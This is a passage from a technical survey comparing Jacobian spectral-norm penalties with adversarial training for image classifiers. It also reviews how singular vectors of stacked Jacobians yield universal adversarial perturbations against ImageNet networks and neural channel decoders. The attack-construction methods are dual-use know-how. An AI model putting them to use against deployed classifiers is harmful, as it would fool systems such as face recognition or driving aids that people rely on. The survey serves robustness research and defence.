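Requiring a single linear region is more restrictive. In the three-unit network, the ball around (1, 1) can have a radius of at most 0.71, and a large network has far more units that could switch. One NeurIPS referee doubted that Roth and colleagues could assume this condition held at a realistic limit such as 8/255, and another pointed out that it would have to hold throughout training. Roth and colleagues answered that the equivalence should hold approximately wherever the Jacobian is nearly constant. They also measured how far it stays nearly constant, and the measurements satisfied the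 first referee.

The attack loss is the most serious restriction, because adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy. With that loss, the attack follows Jᵀ(p − y), where p − y is computed from the label and the current probabilities instead of from the previous product Jδ. Repeating the step is then no longer power iteration, so δ has no general tendency to turn towards v1.

In the small classifier, the theorem's version of adversarial training would reduce sensitivity to x1, while the usual version would reduce sensitivity to x2. Roth and colleagues discuss cross-entropy in an appendix but don't prove an equivalence for it.

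### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments go beyond the theorem, since the adversarial training in them uses cross-entropy. Roth and colleagues trained their seven-layer network in several ways. They chose an attack length of 1.75, the smallest that made the ordinary network misclassify almost every attacked image, and tuned each penalty until the network's clean accuracy was roughly that of the adversarially trained one:

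| Training | Clean accuracy, 7-layer network | Clean accuracy, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Spectral norm of J | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Spectral norms of the weights | 81.5% | – |

Under ten-step PGD, the networks with the spectral penalty were as robust as the adversarially trained ones across the range of attack lengths, and both were far more robust than the ordinary network. The weight penalty lowered clean accuracy by 12 percentage points and added little robustness. Using ten rounds of power iteration per step for the weight norms, instead of one, made no difference.

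With the last hidden layer's Jacobian evaluated at 200 test images, adversarial training and the spectral penalty both considerably shrank its singular values, not only the largest. The weight penalty left them almost unchanged.

*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) argues instead that PGD training suppresses sensitivity along the attack direction and moves it into other directions. Its evidence is the ratio of distances within classes to distances between classes when the inputs contain random noise, which was 1.353 after PGD training and 1.093 after ordinary training. This doesn't contradict the damped singular values. Suppressing one direction raises the other directions' share of the total sensitivity, but the total can still shrink, and the ratio of distances doesn't measure that total. The ratio would also rise if training brought the classes closer together.

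Roth and colleagues then tested how far from an image the Jacobian still describes the network well. They moved away from test images in random and adversarial directions, measuring σ1 and the gap between the hidden layer's actual output and its linear approximation at each distance. In the ordinary network, σ1 grew large and the approximation failed within a short distance of the images. In the adversarially trained and spectrally penalised networks, σ1 stayed low and the approximation remained good up to about the attack length used in training, even in adversarial directions.

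In both kinds of robust network, more of the ReLUs kept their on or off state when noise was added to a test image, so the linear regions around the data were larger. Neither method had an effect around random points far from any image. This supports the argument against penalising the weights, since the useful changes occurred only near the data.

A network that is nearly linear within the attack length nearly meets the theorem's second condition, even if it didn't before training. But the agreement in robustness is less surprising than it would seem from the theorem, because the penalty uses a finite step. With ε = 1.75, both methods train the network on its outputs at points 1.75 away from each image, and they differ only in how they choose the points and measure the change.

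The results also held for the ∞-to-2 norm against attacks that limit the change to each colour value, and on the Street View House Numbers dataset. Roth and colleagues checked that more PGD steps didn't change their conclusions, but they did not use AutoAttack.

### A comparison in which the spectral penalty barely helped

Tsyganov and colleagues got a much less favourable result in 2025. They trained WideResNet-16-10 networks on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, with a penalty of λ times the square of one of several norms. Their own penalty limits the length of J's longest column, which they estimate with TwINEst, the random-sign method from the previous section.

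On CIFAR-100, the network without a penalty kept 24.4% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, and the network with the spectral penalty kept 23.3%. Under PGD, accuracy was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius penalty and 14.5% with the longest-column penalty. On TinyImageNet, the PGD results were:

| Penalty | Products with J per image | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 ± 0.1% |
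| Frobenius norm | 1 | 20.7 ± 0.5% |
| Spectral norm | 3 | 20.0 ± 0.5% |
| Infinity norm (largest absolute row sum) | 3 | 19.7 ± 1.0% |
| Longest column | 5 | 23.4 ± 0.7% |

These are averages over three runs. The longest-column penalty clearly did best under this attack, and the other three are hard to distinguish from no penalty. The Frobenius penalty did at least as well as the spectral one, contrary to what Roth and colleagues expected.

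The two studies most likely disagree because their penalties differed in strength. Roth and colleagues accepted a loss of about nine points of clean accuracy to make their seven-layer network robust. With Tsyganov and colleagues' spectral penalty, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.7%, compared with 75.5% without it. Since the penalty didn't lower clean accuracy, it may have been too weak to change the network much. This is hard to check because their list of training settings doesn't include λ. The same λ would also give penalties of different strengths for different norms, since the squared length of the longest column can be far smaller than σ1².

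The number of classes and of power iterations may matter too. Without a penalty, the CIFAR-100 Jacobians had an average stable rank of 32, so σ1² was only about 3% of the sum of the squared singular values. Three products are about one and a half rounds of power iteration, too few to separate v1 from many directions of similar strength. Even with an exact v1, each step would leave most of the sensitivity in place. Roth and colleagues used ten rounds, and with ten classes σ1² is always at least a tenth of the sum.

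A mismatch of norms is a weaker explanation. Tsyganov and colleagues' attacks could change each colour value by up to 2/255, whereas the spectral norm matches a Euclidean limit. But Roth and colleagues also attacked their spectrally penalised networks under a per-coordinate limit and drew the same conclusions. The longest-column penalty doesn't match the attack either, because it limits the effect of one colour value and the attack changes all of them, so the operator norms don't explain its advantage.

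The attack was also weak. PGD had only two steps, and going from one step to two cut the unpenalised CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 24.4% to 11.7%. More steps would probably cut it further, and a three-point lead under two steps may disappear. The comparison is stronger evidence that a mild spectral penalty does little than that the longest-column penalty makes a network robust.

### Penalties under stronger attacks

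Results under weak attacks have often been misleading. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in both cases. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), two training setups seemed to improve robustness under a mixture of the fast gradient sign method and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

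The best evidence that a classifier trained with a gradient penalty can withstand AutoAttack comes from penalising the loss gradient, the quantity that looked weakest in the small classifier. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, on ImageNet without any attacked images. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries, which is the right norm for an attack that can change each colour value only by a limited amount.

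| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.20% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as much time per batch. A heavier penalty raised accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

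Roth and colleagues had explained the failure of earlier loss-gradient penalties by the lack of iteration: one backward pass corresponds to a single round of the power method, which usually gives a poor approximation to v1. That can't be the main reason if a penalty with one backward pass works this well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point to the activation function instead. They took a ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with smooth functions of a similar shape (GeLU or SiLU), and trained each version both ways:

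| Activation | AutoAttack accuracy, gradient penalty | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 30.58% | 33.40% |

With ReLU, the penalty also lowered clean accuracy to 16.94%. The three-unit network suggests why. Its Jacobian depends on the masks, which stay the same when the weights change by a small enough amount, so the derivative of the penalty doesn't account for the jump when a unit switches. With a smooth activation, the slope of each unit changes gradually, and gradient descent can take the change into account. Adversarial training hardly depends on whether the activation is smooth because it evaluates the network at distant points. The same problem could affect the pointwise spectral penalty, which also differentiates a Jacobian, but should affect the finite-step version less. Neither Roth and colleagues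 nor Tsyganov and colleagues tested smooth activations.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even with smooth activations, training collapsed unless they used an adaptive optimiser and a small initial learning rate, because the gradient's size changes drastically at the start.

Training can also constrain the gradient's direction instead of penalising its size. In another experiment, they trained the network so that the gradient of a likely class's logit was largest along the edges of objects in the picture. The network kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, even though this training put no direct limit on the gradient's length.

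*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) penalises sensitive directions without differentiating with respect to the input. At each layer, the method takes the difference between the values after and before the ReLU, which is non-zero only for units that are off. It passes this difference through the remaining layers with the ReLUs removed, adds a random multiple of the result to the logits, and penalises the network if its prediction changes. In the three-unit network, the difference is (0, 0, 1), which singles out the third unit. Passing this difference backwards gives the input direction (1, 1), which leads straight to the line where that unit switches on. The pointwise spectral penalty has no derivative for this unit.

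They tested the method on MNIST with AutoAttack, expressing the length of the perturbation as a fraction of the picture's length:

| Relative length | Ordinary | Johnson and Rim's penalty | Adversarial, 3 steps | Adversarial, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
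| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

An epoch with the penalty took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for adversarial training with 40 steps. Johnson and Rim emphasise that the penalty matches adversarial training up to a relative perturbation length of about 0.02, but the undefended network loses less than one percentage point there, so there is little robustness to match. Larger perturbations are more informative. At 0.10, the penalty recovers 17 of the 22 points that 40-step training recovers, in about a ninth of the time. Beyond that it falls further behind, which Johnson and Rim attribute to their approximation being local. They also note that their directions don't depend on the label, so the penalty acts in directions where the network is sensitive, whether or not those directions lead to a class boundary.

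## One perturbation direction for many inputs

A universal perturbation is one input change that makes a classifier err on many different inputs. An attacker can compute it once and then add it to any new picture. To look for one with singular vectors, stack the Jacobians of N inputs on top of each other in a tall matrix G. For a unit vector v,

‖Gv‖² = ‖J₁v‖² + ‖J₂v‖² + … + ‖J_N v‖²

so the top right singular vector of G is the direction with the largest summed squared change in the logits, to first order. Power iteration finds it in the usual way, with each round adding up J_iᵀJ_i v over the inputs. The rows of G can also be loss gradients, one per input.

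### Shared directions and opposite signs

Suppose two inputs have loss gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). Then GᵀG = diag(8, 2), so the top right singular vector is (1, 0) and σ1² is 8. This is more than the squared length of either gradient, which is 5, because both gradients have an x1 component of 2 and the squares of these components add up to 8. If the gradients were instead (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which are at right angles, GᵀG would be diag(5, 5), and the squared projections of the two gradients onto any unit direction would sum to 5, the squared length of a single gradient.

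Reversing the sign of a gradient doesn't change GᵀG, so it doesn't change the top singular vector either. If the second gradient is (−2, 1) instead of (2, −1), a step of 0.1 along +x1 still raises the first loss by 0.2 but now lowers the second by 0.2. An attacker who has to add the same change to both inputs does better with the mean gradient, (0, 1), which raises both losses by 0.1 for the same step length. An attacker who can add the change to the first input and subtract it from the second should use x1, which raises both losses by 0.2.

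Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, show that the top right singular vector of the stacked loss gradients is approximately the best direction if the sign and size of the step can vary between inputs. If every input gets the same perturbation, the best direction to first order is the mean gradient.

Stacked logit Jacobians need centring for the same reason as a single one.

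### From boundary normals to hidden layers

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found the first universal perturbations by a search that did not use singular vectors. They went through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation did not change a picture's predicted class, they added the shortest extra step DeepFool could find that did, then projected the result back into the allowed set. They used 10,000 ImageNet training pictures and allowed each colour value to change by at most 10 out of 255. Across six networks, the perturbations changed the predicted class of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 other pictures. This share, called the fooling rate, counts changed predictions whether or not the original prediction was correct.

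To explain the result, they computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many pictures. Each perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle. They rescaled these normal vectors to length one, collected them in a matrix, and found that its singular values fell off much faster than those of a matrix of random unit vectors. Most of the normal vectors therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than a picture has.

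In a test on the network CaffeNet, with perturbations about 4% as long as an average picture, a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled the network on nearly 38% of new pictures. A random vector from the whole input space fooled it on 10%, and the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%, so both the subspace and the direction within it matter. Shuffling the training pictures gave five perturbations for GoogLeNet whose pairwise cosines never exceeded 0.1, so there may also be many good directions.

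Valentin Khrulkov and Ivan Oseledets replaced the search with a singular vector in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*. They stacked the Jacobians of a hidden layer at 64 pictures, on the assumption that a large change there would carry through to the prediction. Because they limited the change to each colour value, they used the generalized power method, with p = ∞ and q = 10. For an early layer of the VGG-19 network, the stacked matrix would fill about 30 terabytes, so they worked only with products. They allowed changes of 10 out of 255 and tested on 50,000 ImageNet pictures:

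| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooled | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

Even 16 pictures were enough for a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19. The 2016 search needs roughly 3,000 pictures for similar rates.

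Within one network, a larger singular value did not mean a higher fooling rate. In both networks, the layer with the smallest value gave the best perturbation. In a third network, ResNet50, the perturbation from the layer with the largest value (139) fooled the network on 34% of pictures, while the perturbation from a layer with a value of 60 fooled it on 44%. One reason is that the singular values of different layers have no common scale. Doubling the outputs of a ReLU layer and halving the next layer's weights doubles the first layer's singular value without changing any prediction.

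Khrulkov and Oseledets report that singular values roughly match fooling rates across networks. They say that VGG-19 generally has the largest singular values and ResNet50 the smallest, and the best fooling rates are 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. But VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19 at all four layers in their table, so the match depends mostly on ResNet50. The scale problem also applies to comparisons between networks, and three networks are too few to establish a trend.

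VGG-19's singular vector fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than their own singular vectors did. It fooled VGG-16 on 60% of pictures, compared with 52% for VGG-16's own vector, and ResNet50 on 47%, compared with 44% for ResNet50's own.

### Why a few inputs are enough

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, give a simpler construction and prove that it works with small samples. They attack each image separately, rescale the attack directions to length one, stack them as the rows of a matrix, and take its top right singular vector v.

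Let λ be the average squared cosine between v and the attack directions. If the cosine for some input is at least δ in size, a step along v that is 1/δ times as long as the original attack goes just as far in the attack's own direction. It therefore crosses the boundary too, provided the boundary is flat or curves towards the input. The share of inputs with a smaller cosine is at most

(1 − λ) / (1 − δ²)

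With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the universal direction misses at most 13% of the inputs that the separate attacks fooled, but the step is twice as long. With λ = 0.5 it could miss 67%, so the guarantee is useful only if one direction dominates. In the proof, the sign of the step can depend on the input. A single fixed perturbation, with the better of the two signs, is guaranteed to fool only half as many inputs.

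The sample size enters through the matrix uuᵀ, where u is an input's attack direction. The average of these matrices over a sample approaches the average over all inputs, because the parts peculiar to single inputs tend to cancel while the shared part remains. For a relative error of ε, the number of inputs needed grows as

log(d) / (λε²)

where d is the number of input coordinates. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture, but the logarithm is only 1.5 times as large. A small error in the matrix then means a small error in v, unless the top two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

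For λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2,400 ImageNet pictures, times an unspecified constant. Kamath and colleagues got the same fooling rates with 64 pictures as with 1,024, and acknowledge that the theory is weaker than the experiments. Using loss gradients from 64 pictures and a perturbation 14% as long as an average picture, they fooled VGG19 on 38% of pictures and ResNet50 on 28%. With the same 64 pictures, the 2016 search reached 31% and 28%. Kamath and colleagues concede that the hidden-layer attack is stronger than theirs.

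*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, by Elvis Dohmatob, Chuan Guo and Morgane Goibert, extends the argument from one direction to a subspace, for classifiers with two classes. The bound depends on two quantities:

- **Distance:** the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary that DeepFool uses.
- **Alignment:** the length α of the part of the unit gradient that lies in the subspace.

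For a linear classifier, a step of length ε within the subspace reaches the boundary from any input whose distance to the boundary is at most αε. For curved classifiers whose gradients change slowly, the proof requires this distance to be at most αε/2. A random 100-dimensional subspace of ImageNet's input space has an α of about 0.026, so in the linear case the step must be about 39 times the distance to the boundary. The leading singular vectors of the stacked gradient directions span the subspace with the largest average α², which explains why they work much better than random directions.

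The step can again differ from input to input, so the bound doesn't describe one fixed perturbation. The experiments used small networks and simple data such as handwritten 0s and 8s. They also subtracted the mean from the gradient directions, while the proof requires the directions unchanged. For example, subtracting the mean from the gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which changes the top singular vector's direction from the x1 axis to the x2 axis. The subtraction removes the shared component that a fixed perturbation exploits. The measured fooling rates still stayed above the bound.

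Fixing the sign may lower the fooling rate only slightly. Choi and Farnia attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with steps up to 10% as long as an average picture. Their direction fooled the network on 94.8% of pictures when they chose the sign and size for each picture, and on 92.2% with one fixed step. A universal perturbation they optimised by gradient steps fooled it on only 56.3%. That baseline looks weak, because the 2016 search found a perturbation less than half as long that fooled a ResNet-152 on 88.5% of pictures.

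### Changing only a few pixels

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, look for a singular vector with few non-zero entries. After each round of the generalized power method, they set all but the largest entries to zero, keeping fewer as the rounds go on. With 256 pictures and changes to 5% of the pixels, they fooled three ResNets on about 94% of test pictures, a vision transformer on 52.5%, and EfficientNetB3 on 15%. The dense 2018 method fooled the nine networks tested, including these five, on 13% to 50%.

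The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable because the sparse perturbation could change a pixel by the full range, while the dense one was limited to 10/255. Changing 5% of the values by the full range gives a Euclidean length 5.7 times that of changing all of them by 10/255. On four of the networks, Kuvshinova and colleagues also found that the sparse attack needs to change only 0.27% to 0.56% of the pixels to match the dense one. Even then, the sparse perturbation is 1.3 to 1.9 times as long, so it has less effect per unit of length.

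### Jacobian penalties as a defence

Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network on ten of them, then computed a new one against the trained network. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before the training. After a second round of training, the rate was 80.0%.

Co, Martinez Rego and Lupu (2021), in *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried Hoffman and colleagues' Frobenius penalty instead. The squared spectral norm of the stack is at most the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the individual Jacobians, so shrinking each Jacobian limits what any shared direction can do. (Their derivation adds products between different inputs' Jacobians, which belong to a sum of matrices and not to a stack. Their bound still holds, but for N Jacobians of equal norm it is √N times larger than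 necessary.)

They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits. The perturbations could change each pixel by 20% of its range on the first and 15% on the second:

| Training | MNIST: clean error | MNIST: error under attack | Fashion: clean error | Fashion: error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92% | 85.88% | 9.16% | 86.63% |
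| On universal perturbations | 1.81% | 27.49% | 16.66% | 34.10% |
| Frobenius penalty | 0.90% | 20.47% | 9.15% | 29.96% |

The penalty did not reduce clean accuracy, a much better trade-off than the previous section's penalties achieved against attacks on single inputs. This may be partly because the penalty also made the Jacobians less alike. The median cosine between two inputs' Jacobians, flattened into vectors, fell from 0.58 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.46 to 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST. The Frobenius bound doesn't depend on this alignment, but the spectral norm of the stack does. For N Jacobians with the same spectral norm σ, the stack's norm ranges from σ, if each Jacobian's input directions are at right angles to the others', to √N σ, if they all share a top input direction.

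Co and colleagues used one kind of attack, a 100-iteration gradient search, on small greyscale images. Their results are therefore weak evidence about ImageNet networks or about attacks designed with the penalty in mind.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Universal perturbations still work on standard image networks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) found that these perturbations cut the ImageNet accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 50% relative to its accuracy on clean pictures, and that of MoCoV3, a version that learned its features without labels, by 38%. Researchers are still developing defences. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) proposes one and lists face recognition, driving, speech recognition and malware detection as applications at risk.

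Iterative optimisation now competes with singular vectors for attacks on images, but it needs more data. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) uses 500 or 10,000 images and reports higher fooling rates than earlier optimisation methods on five ImageNet networks.

Singular vectors did better against neural networks that recover messages from noisy radio signals. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each signal several times, averaged the loss gradients for that signal, and took the top singular vector of the stacked averages. The perturbation's norm was at most 0.1% of the signal's. In one typical setting, a decoder called CrossMPT failed on one message in 1,500 without an attack, one in 1,200 with a random perturbation,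 one in 200 with a universal perturbation built by gradient steps, and one in 160 with the singular vector. At the two noisier settings, the singular vector did more damage than the gradient-built perturbation in all 16 comparisons, which covered two decoders and four codes.

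## How well the spectral norm tracks resistance to attack

A lower spectral norm doesn't by itself mean that a classifier is harder to fool, because dividing all the logits by 10 divides σ1 by 10 without moving any decision boundary. The margin m also shrinks tenfold, so the guaranteed radius, m / (√2σ1), stays the same.

Ranking two unrelated classifiers by spectral norm can give the wrong order of resistance to attack. Suppose that at some image the first has a spectral norm of 2 and a margin of 1, the second has a spectral norm of 20 and a margin of 20, and both Jacobians are constant nearby. The guaranteed radii are 0.35 and 0.71, so the classifier with ten times the spectral norm has twice the radius.

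The margin has to be divided by the spectral norm on each input before any averaging over inputs. Suppose two classifiers both have margins of 1 and 9 on two pictures. The first classifier has spectral norms of 1 and 9 on those pictures, and the second has 9 and 1, so their average margins and average norms are identical. But the first classifier's ratio of margin to norm is 1 on both pictures, while the second's is 1/9 on the first picture, so the second classifier protects that picture much less.

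The logit margin alone isn't a reliable measure of resistance to attack either. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) tests whether inputs with larger margins are also further from the decision boundary, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation is 0.28 for one adversarially trained WideResNet, so the margin orders about 64% of pairs correctly. For a ResNet-18 it is 0.72, or 86% of pairs. If a network were equally sensitive at every input, the margin would order nearly all pairs correctly, so the low value suggests that the WideResNet's sensitivity varies a lot between inputs.

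### Pixel units and picture size

The spectral norm depends on the units of the input as much as on the scale of the logits. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) divides colour values by their standard deviation, about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network with a spectral norm of 10 in those units has a norm of 50 on the 0-to-1 scale and about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

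Before training, a unit with d inputs usually gets random weights with variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps its output at a similar size for any d. A typical weight is then about 1/√d in size, and the length of the weight vector doesn't depend on d. But an attacker who can change every input by ε can move the output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows as √d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in untrained deep ReLU networks of almost any architecture, the length of each logit's gradient does not depend on d, the number of colour values in the input, while the first-order effect of an attack with a fixed limit on the change to each colour value grows as √d. A limit on the attack's Euclidean length gives the same result if that limit also grows as √d, which keeps the change per colour value constant. A 224 by 224 picture has 49 times as many colour values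 as a CIFAR-10 picture, so with equal gradient lengths the same change per colour value would have about seven times the effect.

To test whether this still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks of similar structure at each size. Accuracy on unattacked images didn't depend on the size. After ordinary training, the 1-norm of the loss gradient still grew as √d, and the networks became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this growth as it was made stronger, and eventually removed it. Multiplying every measured norm by √d would therefore be the wrong correction for robust networks.

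Enlarging a picture can also change the spectral norm directly. If each pixel becomes a 7 by 7 block of copies, a change to one original pixel becomes 49 equal changes, with a combined Euclidean length seven times that of the original change. The spectral norm with respect to the enlarged picture can then be as little as a seventh of its original value, even though the classifier treats the original pictures as before.

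### When gradient size does predict attacks

The link between gradients and attacks can be close when the architecture, units and picture size are all fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many networks with the same six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. They penalised the loss gradient, trained against single-step attacks or seven-step PGD, or used a penalty based on Hein and Andriushchenko's pairwise bound, each at several strengths. They then attacked the networks with PGD, changing each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range.

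When the share of pictures whose prediction an attack could change was plotted against the average length of the loss gradient, the networks fell close to a single curve, however they were trained. This is strong evidence that gradients explain most of the vulnerability to very small perturbations. It is weaker evidence about σ1, because the loss gradient is a different quantity, and about RobustBench's limit of 8/255, because that limit is six times the size of the perturbations tested.

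The measurement also depends on which pictures are used. As training went on in these experiments, the gradients shrank on the training pictures but grew on the test pictures, so measuring them on training data would have given the wrong trend.

Misclassified pictures can also distort a test-set average. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared an adversarially trained Swin Transformer with one trained to have small loss gradients. The two had similar accuracy under attack, but on clean pictures that they misclassified, the adversarially trained network's gradients were mostly large, while the other network's included many small ones. Only correctly classified pictures count towards robust accuracy, so it makes sense to average the gradient sizes over those pictures alone.

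### Earlier evidence about generalisation

Some of the work that people cite for Jacobian norms concerns generalisation, meaning how well a classifier does on new, unmodified data. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, used the spectral norm to bound the gap between the error rates on training data and on new data. The argument goes as follows:

1. A large margin and a small spectral norm nearby keep a training picture far from the decision boundary. Let γ be a distance that every training picture exceeds.
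2. Cover the space of pictures with balls of radius γ/2. A new picture in the same ball as a training picture of its own class is at most γ away from it, so it gets the same, correct prediction.
3. The classifier can therefore only make new mistakes in balls that contain no training picture of the right class. The fewer balls it takes to cover the data, the smaller the possible gap.

If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the bound is proportional to γ^(−k/2) divided by the square root of the number of training pictures. Depth and width affect the bound only through the Jacobian. Halving the spectral norm with the margins unchanged doubles the guaranteed γ, which divides the bound's main term by 32 when k = 10.

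The formula supports the idea that the spectral norm matters, but it can't predict real error rates. With ten classes, 50,000 training images, k = 10 and a surface whose size constant is ten times γ, it allows error rates to differ by about 53,000, though they can't differ by more than 1. The published distance bound is also too large by a factor of two, because Sokolić and colleagues multiply the margin by √2 when they should divide it by √2. With logits (x, −x) at x = 1, the margin is 2, the spectral norm is √2 and the boundary is 1 away, but their formula guarantees a distance of 2.

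Novak, Bahri and colleagues looked for the effect in thousands of trained networks in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). Their CIFAR-10 experiment covers 2,160 fully connected networks with different depths, widths, activations and optimisers, all with 100% training accuracy. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian over test images. Networks with smaller norms generally had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy.

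Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. Both the gap and the norm were smaller in networks trained with correct labels rather than random ones, with data augmentation rather than without it, with ReLUs rather than saturating activations, and with small batches rather than the full dataset.

The logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than the probability Jacobian, perhaps partly because of confidence. The probability Jacobian is small where a network is certain, so its average partly reflects how many test pictures the network is unsure about, and those are the pictures it is most likely to get wrong. On individual pictures, the highest norms were mostly for misclassified ones. But some misclassified pictures had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified pictures, which would be expected if the network was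 confident in those mistakes.

None of this measures resistance to attack, and Novak and colleagues say that they study average sensitivity and typical generalisation. A classifier can generalise well and still have no resistance to attack. RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet, for example, is accurate on clean pictures but misclassifies every attacked one.

### A metric based on the Fisher matrix

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the largest eigenvalue of F as a general robustness metric. Using probabilities doesn't remove the metric's dependence on logit scale, because F vanishes when predictions are confident. It is therefore unclear whether the metric still works on real networks.

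They trained three convolutional networks (DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG16) and one transformer (ViT-B-16) without pretraining. They enlarged all CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. For their main comparison, they used networks adversarially trained with the CW attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed to find short perturbations. They then attacked the networks with 20 steps of CW and 20 steps of PGD, with a limit of 8/255 for PGD. They report a sample size of 500 pictures. Success rates count only pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

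| Network | Average eigenvalue | Average of 1/eigenvalue | Fooled by CW | Fooled by PGD | Gradient length | CLEVER's gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% | 0.29 | 1.99 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% | 0.47 | 2.93 |

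The average eigenvalue ranks the networks in the same order as the two gradient measures, and the average reciprocal ranks them in the same order as CW. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two versions of their metric can, to some extent, replace CLEVER and CW.

Four networks are too few to support this claim. They can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match the CW order perfectly about 4% of the time, and testing two versions of the metric against two attacks gave four chances of a match. The average eigenvalue puts one of the six pairs of networks in the wrong order for CW and two for PGD. A random ranking would do at least that well about 17% of the time for CW and 38% for PGD.

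Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had trained against CW. But a metric that doesn't depend on the attack should also predict how well a network resists attacks it hasn't trained against. In their comparison of two ResNet18s, training against CW reduced the average eigenvalue by 66% and CW's success rate by 68%, from 93.64% to 29.60%. PGD still fooled the network on 86.67% of pictures, so someone who relied on the eigenvalue would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

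The success rates in the table are also uncertain. The two percentages in each row are exact fractions with the same denominator: 77 for DenseNet121, 74 for ResNet18, 66 for ViT-B-16 and 84 for VGG16. This suggests that the rates come from about 100 pictures per network instead of 500. The three highest PGD rates would then have standard errors of two to four percentage points, so the order of those three networks is unclear.

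VGG16 is the most robust network in the table by every measure. It is second worst in the study's theoretical ranking, which comes from products of layer norms, but that may only reflect how loose those products are. However, in another table in the same study, VGG16 has the lowest average reciprocal of the four networks on CIFAR-10, at 1.04 compared with 11.44 for ViT-B-16, which would make it the least robust. The networks in that table may have been trained differently.

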